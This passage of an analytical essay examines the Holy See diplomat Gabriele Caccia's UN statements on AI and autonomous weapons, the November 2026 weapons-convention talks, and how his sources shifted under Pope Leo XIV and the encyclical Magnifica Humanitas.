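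Supporters of a treaty can reply that the laws of war depend on somebody applying them. Whether an attack would cause excessive harm depends on the circumstances, and to punish an unlawful attack, a court must find a person who knew or should have known what would happen. If a machine chose the target, the commander, the operator and the manufacturer could each plausibly blame the others. Caccia's remark about legal accountability on 22 May is relevant to this gap. A treaty could close it by specifying who must approve an attack and on what information.

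The argument about accuracy is harder to answer, because if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, a state that refused them on principle would be accepting additional deaths. The Holy See's moral argument implies that states should refuse them anyway, but Caccia never defended accepting those deaths. A treaty would keep many of the benefits if it required human judgment but still let soldiers use AI to check targets and call off attacks.

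Competition is in some ways a reason for a treaty, since a government may be willing to give up a weapon only if its rivals do the same. But each would need to know that the others were complying. This is harder to check for autonomous weapons than for missiles, which inspectors can count, because a software update could remove a drone's need for a person's approval. Caccia praised the work of nuclear inspectors in both of his opening statements to the First Committee, but did not suggest how anyone could verify a ban on autonomous weapons. This is the most serious practical gap in his proposal, and it makes the demand that all states stop immediately, before any system of checks exists, especially unlikely to succeed.

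### The outcome of the talks in 2026

Caccia had left the UN by the time of the deadline. Most governments favoured a treaty, and in May 2026 Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) reported that 130 supported binding rules. In September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Then 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

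The decisive meeting was a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. The convention has protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The Holy See is one of its 128 parties and can take part in its decisions, which it cannot do in the General Assembly. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

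Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reported that Guterres urged the delegates in a video message to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed that negotiations begin. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the delegates weakened the proposal. A clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and during the last night the delegates replaced it with "elaborate". They also changed "protocol" to "instrument" and removed the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press also reported that activists blamed Russia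 and the United States for blocking stronger language.

The parties now have until 2028 to draft an instrument, and they have left open whether it will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could also view it negatively. By the standard of Caccia's requests, the result was a failure, because states had neither concluded a treaty by December 2026 nor agreed to stop developing the weapons during the talks.

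Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. The General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which Caccia urged all states to join. By April 2025 that treaty had 73 parties, according to Christian, but they did not include the United States or Russia, which together own about 88 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons would likewise not bind the military powers best able to build them if they stayed out, though it might still make the weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

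## Did Caccia's emphasis change under Pope Leo XIV?

Caccia's requests to governments on AI changed little after Leo's election in May 2025. The clearest change was that his mission began quoting Leo. It had done so in a statement on AI by December 2025, though Caccia himself apparently did not quote Leo on AI until he had moved to Washington.

### What Leo has said about AI

Two days after his election, Leo explained his choice of name to the cardinals, according to USCCB's *Pope Leo* (2025), a report from the US bishops' conference. He chose it mainly because Leo XIII had responded to the social problems of "the first great industrial revolution" in his 1891 encyclical, *Rerum Novarum*. He said the Church now offers its social teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI that pose "new challenges for the defense of human dignity, justice and labor".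 The parallel makes AI primarily a question about work and justice, whereas *Antiqua et Nova* begins with the nature of intelligence.

AI was a smaller theme in Leo XIV's (2025) *Audience with the Diplomatic Corps accredited to the Holy See* on 16 May, which focused on peace, justice and truth. He mentioned it twice, praising Francis's attention to it and listing its ethical use with migration and the protection of the planet among "the challenges of our time" that nobody can face alone. He also asked governments to renew multilateral diplomacy, which was Caccia's work at the United Nations.

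The phrase "defining challenge" is probably a journalist's summary of these speeches. Leo did not use it when he spoke to the ambassadors, and his sentence to the cardinals mentions only "new challenges". Reporters tended to strengthen his words. For example, TechInformed wrote that he had identified AI as "one of the most pressing issues facing humanity", which is a stronger claim than the words it quoted from him.

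In July 2025 Leo sent a message to the AI for Good summit, a UN meeting in Geneva. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Secretary of State, signed it on his behalf and Archbishop Balestrero read it out, according to Vatican City State's *Message from His Holiness Leo XIV* (2025). Parolin wrote that AI can simulate parts of human reasoning but cannot replicate moral discernment or form genuine relationships. He held users as well as developers responsible for its ethical use, and he encouraged "coordinated local and global governance of AI". The two dicasteries had already made the points about judgment and responsibility under Francis, so the main change was that the message carried Leo's authority. Since Caccia took his instructions from Parolin's office, the message is good evidence of what his superiors wanted that summer.

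Leo gave his fullest treatment of AI a year later, in his first encyclical. He dated it 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican released it on 25 May. Catholic Review reported that the speakers at the presentation included Cardinal Fernández, who had signed *Antiqua et Nova*, and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) contrasts two building projects from the Bible. The people of Babel build a tower out of pride, with one language and one plan, and end up scattered. Nehemiah rebuilds the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family its own section and listening to their concerns. Leo uses the stories to argue that much depends on who builds technology and for whom, so the choice is not between accepting and rejecting it. He writes that technology is "never neutral", because it takes on the characteristics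 of the people who make, finance, regulate and use it.

He also argues in paragraph 5 that states once directed most innovation, but the main developers are now private companies, often transnational, with more resources than many governments. Leo wants adequate regulation but thinks it is not enough, because people must also ask who holds this power and how they use it. The shift to private companies is a difficulty for the kind of diplomacy Caccia practised, because treaties bind states and the UN can reach an AI company only through governments willing to regulate it.

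### The statement of December 2025

On 17 December 2025, a representative of the Holy See spoke about AI at the General Assembly's review of the results of the World Summit on the Information Society. This UN process began two decades earlier with meetings in Geneva and Tunis on spreading the benefits of digital technology.

The Holy See Mission (2025) quoted Leo twice. The first quotation came from an address he had given twelve days earlier, in which he said that AI had opened new horizons for creativity but raised serious concerns about "humanity's openness to truth and beauty, and capacity for wonder and contemplation." The second came from his November message to the Builders AI Forum in Rome, in which he asked developers for systems that reflect "justice, solidarity and a genuine reverence for life."

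This worry differs from the one about inequality that Caccia had raised in May. Everyone could have equal access to AI and still lose the habit of contemplation. The mission did not explain how that would happen, but presumably it meant that a person who gets a finished answer at once has less reason to keep looking at a thing and wondering about it. The quotation was new, but *Antiqua et Nova* had already expressed a similar idea when it described human intelligence as open to truth beyond what is useful. Caccia had left that description out of his May speeches.

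The mission attached no request to the passage on wonder. Its practical points were about protecting users, "particularly children", from the misuse of digital technology and making the benefits available in developing countries. Children had also been a subject at the Builders AI Forum, where one speaker was Megan Garcia, whose son had killed himself after interacting with a chatbot, according to Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV calls on Catholics to lead in ethical AI development* (2025). The mission did not mention her case, and its remark about children covered digital technology in general.

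The mission mostly welcomed what governments had already negotiated, in particular a section on human rights and ethics in the document that the Assembly adopted without a vote later that day. On AI, the document encouraged training programmes and wider access to open models, data and computing power, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Amended Third Committee Text*. The mission asked for no treaty or new institution. Individual delegations had three minutes each, which left little time for argument.

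The December text also seems to draw on the July message, in which Parolin called for "ethical management and regulatory frameworks" and wanted AI to serve "the interests of humanity as a whole". It repeats both phrases without quotation marks.

We cannot safely credit the speech to Caccia, because the mission published it without a speaker's name. UN Transcripts' *Asamblea General, 67ª sesión plenaria, 80° período de sesiones* (2025), an automatic transcript, labels the speaker only "Observer", and in Digital Watch's *Morning session* (2025) the chair introduces only a "distinguished representative" of the Holy See. The Holy See Mission's *Newsletter November 2025 Edition* (2025) gives further reason for caution, since it uses "Archbishop Caccia delivers" for one speech and "The Holy See delivers" for another. A colleague may also have been speaking for the mission that month, since Independent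 Catholic News' *Holy See at UN* (2025) illustrated the mission's 3 December statement on Ukraine with a photograph of Monsignor Robert Murphy. The December text is therefore evidence of the mission's position while Caccia led it, but only weak evidence of his own emphasis.

### The statements side by side

Between April and October 2025, Caccia gave seven statements with passages on AI. The table adds the December statement for comparison.

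| Date | Forum | Main demand on AI | Authority cited on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 8 April 2025 | Disarmament Commission | A legal framework for AI and other new technologies in weapons | Francis's 2024 peace message |
| 6 May | Economic and Social Council | International regulation based on ethical principles | Pact for the Future, Rome Call |
| 7 May | Forum on science, technology and innovation | Common ethical guardrails for the new UN bodies | *Antiqua et Nova*, Rome Call |
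| 22 May | Security Council | A binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026 | No papal or Vatican text |
| 17 October | First Committee, general debate | Support for a treaty by 2026 | The UN Secretary-General |
| 21 October | First Committee, nuclear weapons | Sustained attention to AI in nuclear command | No papal or Vatican text |
| 24 October | First Committee, conventional weapons | A treaty by 2026, and no development or use meanwhile | No papal or Vatican text |
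| 17 December (speaker unnamed) | General Assembly, information society review | Ethical safeguards, protection of children, wider access | Leo, twice |

In his last months at the UN, Caccia spoke about subjects related to AI but did not address AI itself. On 11 November he named "emerging technologies" among the growing threats to peacekeepers, along with misinformation and armed groups. He spoke about social development in February, and the summary in the Holy See Mission's *Newsletter February 2026 Edition* (2026) mentions poverty, the family and faith-based organisations but not AI. In March, according to the Mission's *Newsletter March 2026 Edition* (2026), he warned about discrimination online, said that racism now works through subtle mechanisms, including digital ones, and asked for better digital literacy education. He may have had algorithms partly in mind, but the summary does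 not mention them.

### Why the sources changed and the demands did not

Caccia made the same request for a treaty in the First Committee in October 2024, under Francis, and in October 2025, under Leo. This suggests that Leo did not change Caccia's priorities, but the First Committee is the only forum where Caccia spoke about AI under both popes. He did not speak at length about AI and development after Leo's election, so his speeches do not allow a similar comparison on that subject.

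A later statement by his colleagues partly fills the gap. On 19 June 2026, after Caccia had left, the Holy See Mission (2026) addressed the co-chairs of the Scientific Panel, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Caccia had wanted ethical guardrails for the panel. The mission said that ethics must inform the technical work from the outset and not be "an afterthought". The subject was the same as Caccia's and the request was nearly the same, but the mission drew on the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which it quoted twice, instead of *Antiqua et Nova*. It also reused Leo's sentence about technology never being neutral, with slightly different verbs and no quotation marks, much as Caccia's drafters had reused a message from Francis on 6 May 2025.

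One of the two quotations, from paragraph 104, adds to what Caccia had said. Leo writes that people must judge how a system is designed and what "vision of the human person and society" its data and models contain, as well as whether someone uses it for a good purpose. For example, an employer might follow every rule for using software that ranks applicants only by their predicted output, but the ranking would still treat output as the measure of a person. Guardrails on use would not prevent this, so by 2026 the mission was asking for slightly more than Caccia had, though in the same direction.

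Caccia switched from quoting Francis to quoting Leo mostly because papal envoys customarily quote the reigning pope. He quoted Francis in October 2024 and April 2025, then Leo on arms spending in October 2025 and on poverty, dialogue between religions, racism and slavery in early 2026. There was no reigning pope when he spoke on 6 and 7 May 2025, which may be one reason he relied so heavily on *Antiqua et Nova* on 7 May, although two speeches are too few to be sure.

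The custom is not a strict rule. The Good Newsroom's *Holy See Permanent Observer Delivers Statement to United Nations* (2026) shows that Caccia opened a January 2026 statement on crimes against humanity by recalling a reflection from 1953. Archbishop Gallagher cited the older note in the Security Council four months after Leo's election, so it was still usable under a new pope. The custom also does not explain why Caccia gave no papal source for his remarks on AI that October, when the July message was available. The most likely reason is that the message was of little use in a disarmament debate. It mentions the military only in a list of fields that AI is transforming, and it does not mention autonomous weapons.

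The subjects of the meetings explain Caccia's demands better than either the pope or the custom does. He gave both of his development speeches before the election, and all four of his later statements on AI were about weapons or nuclear command. This does not show that Leo turned him from poverty to war, because Caccia had already spoken about weapons in April, at the Disarmament Commission, and the First Committee deals with weapons every October whoever is pope. These few short texts cannot rule out that Leo changed the Holy See's priorities in private instructions, but none of Caccia's demands in them needs that explanation.

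### Caccia on Magnifica Humanitas in Washington

As nuncio, Caccia began to draw mainly on Leo's encyclical when he spoke about AI. On 3 June 2026 he addressed more than 400 policymakers, technology executives and academics at a Washington gala honouring people who work on AI. Decode39's *The Algorithm and Humanism* reported that he compared AI with the industrial revolution, as Leo had done when explaining his choice of name. Caccia told the guests that no single field could guide the technology, which needed "science and policy, business and public service, ethics and faith." He also said that human dignity and the common good must guide AI at every stage of its development and use.

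In the remarks that Decode39 quotes, Caccia did not ask for a treaty, a ban or any binding rule. This differs from his UN speeches, but his job and audience had also changed. At the UN he addressed governments that could negotiate a treaty. In Washington he was a guest in a country whose government had rejected global rules for AI, and he spoke partly to people who sell AI. His principles suited the occasion because almost everyone there could accept them, but they also put little pressure on anyone, since an executive can endorse human dignity without changing a product.

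A week later Caccia gave his first address to the US bishops, in Orlando. According to the summary in USCCB's *Address of Papal Nuncio Most Rev. Gabriele Caccia* (2026), he spoke of the "opportunities presented by new realities such as artificial intelligence", with reference to the encyclical. His other subjects included peace, renewal in the Church and the wounds of abuse. The word "opportunities" may be the summariser's, so it is only weak evidence that he had become more optimistic about AI.

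On 9 September he spoke at a public discussion of the encyclical at Georgetown University (Georgetown University, *AI, Catholic Social Teaching, and Pope Leo’s Invitation to Dialogue*, 2026). According to the National Catholic Reporter (2026), he said that the encyclical grew out of the pope listening to scientists, engineers, political leaders, parents and teachers, and that Leo had come to believe that AI "needs to be disarmed". Caccia called this a strong claim, capable of "attracting attention, awakening conscience and lighting paths forward for humanity."

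Those words are almost exactly Leo's. Presenting the encyclical on 25 May, Leo XIV (2026) said he chose the word "disarmed" because the moment needed words capable of "attracting attention, awakening consciences and indicating paths forward for humanity". Like Caccia, he described the conviction as the result of listening. Caccia may have credited him in the hall, but anyone who reads only the news report could mistake the pope's explanation for the nuncio's own opinion. The appeal for "moral leadership" on AI in the same report came from Jasmine Sun, a journalist on the panel.

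The meaning of "disarmed" is also not entirely clear. Leo compared AI with nuclear weapons and said that every great technical power needs moral discernment and "public control". The Holy See wants to abolish nuclear weapons, but Leo cannot want to abolish AI, because he calls it a valuable tool in one of the encyclical's headings. He most plausibly means that the public should be able to control AI, so that its owners cannot use it to dominate others. In 2025 Caccia had asked for disarmament in the ordinary sense, a ban on a class of weapons by a fixed date. The National Catholic Reporter doesn't quote anything he said about that ban at Georgetown, although the deadline was less than four months away.

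Some critics complained that the encyclical offers no specific policy solutions. Anna Rowlands, a Durham University theologian who had spoken at its launch, answered them at Georgetown. She thought the complaint came from a misunderstanding, because "the task of the church is not to offer solutions". In her view, people should find solutions by reasoning together, and the pope wanted to create a public space for that.

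Her answer is reasonable for an encyclical. Popes have no special knowledge of how to test an AI model, and detailed technical advice would soon be out of date. It is less convincing for the Holy See as a whole, whose diplomats do propose solutions. On weapons, Caccia had named an instrument and a deadline, so governments could tell whether they had met his request. On civilian uses of AI, he offered only principles and the voluntary Rome Call. He had argued on 7 May that the poor suffer when basic services depend entirely on AI, so he could have asked governments to guarantee that anyone can still reach a human official, doctor or teacher.
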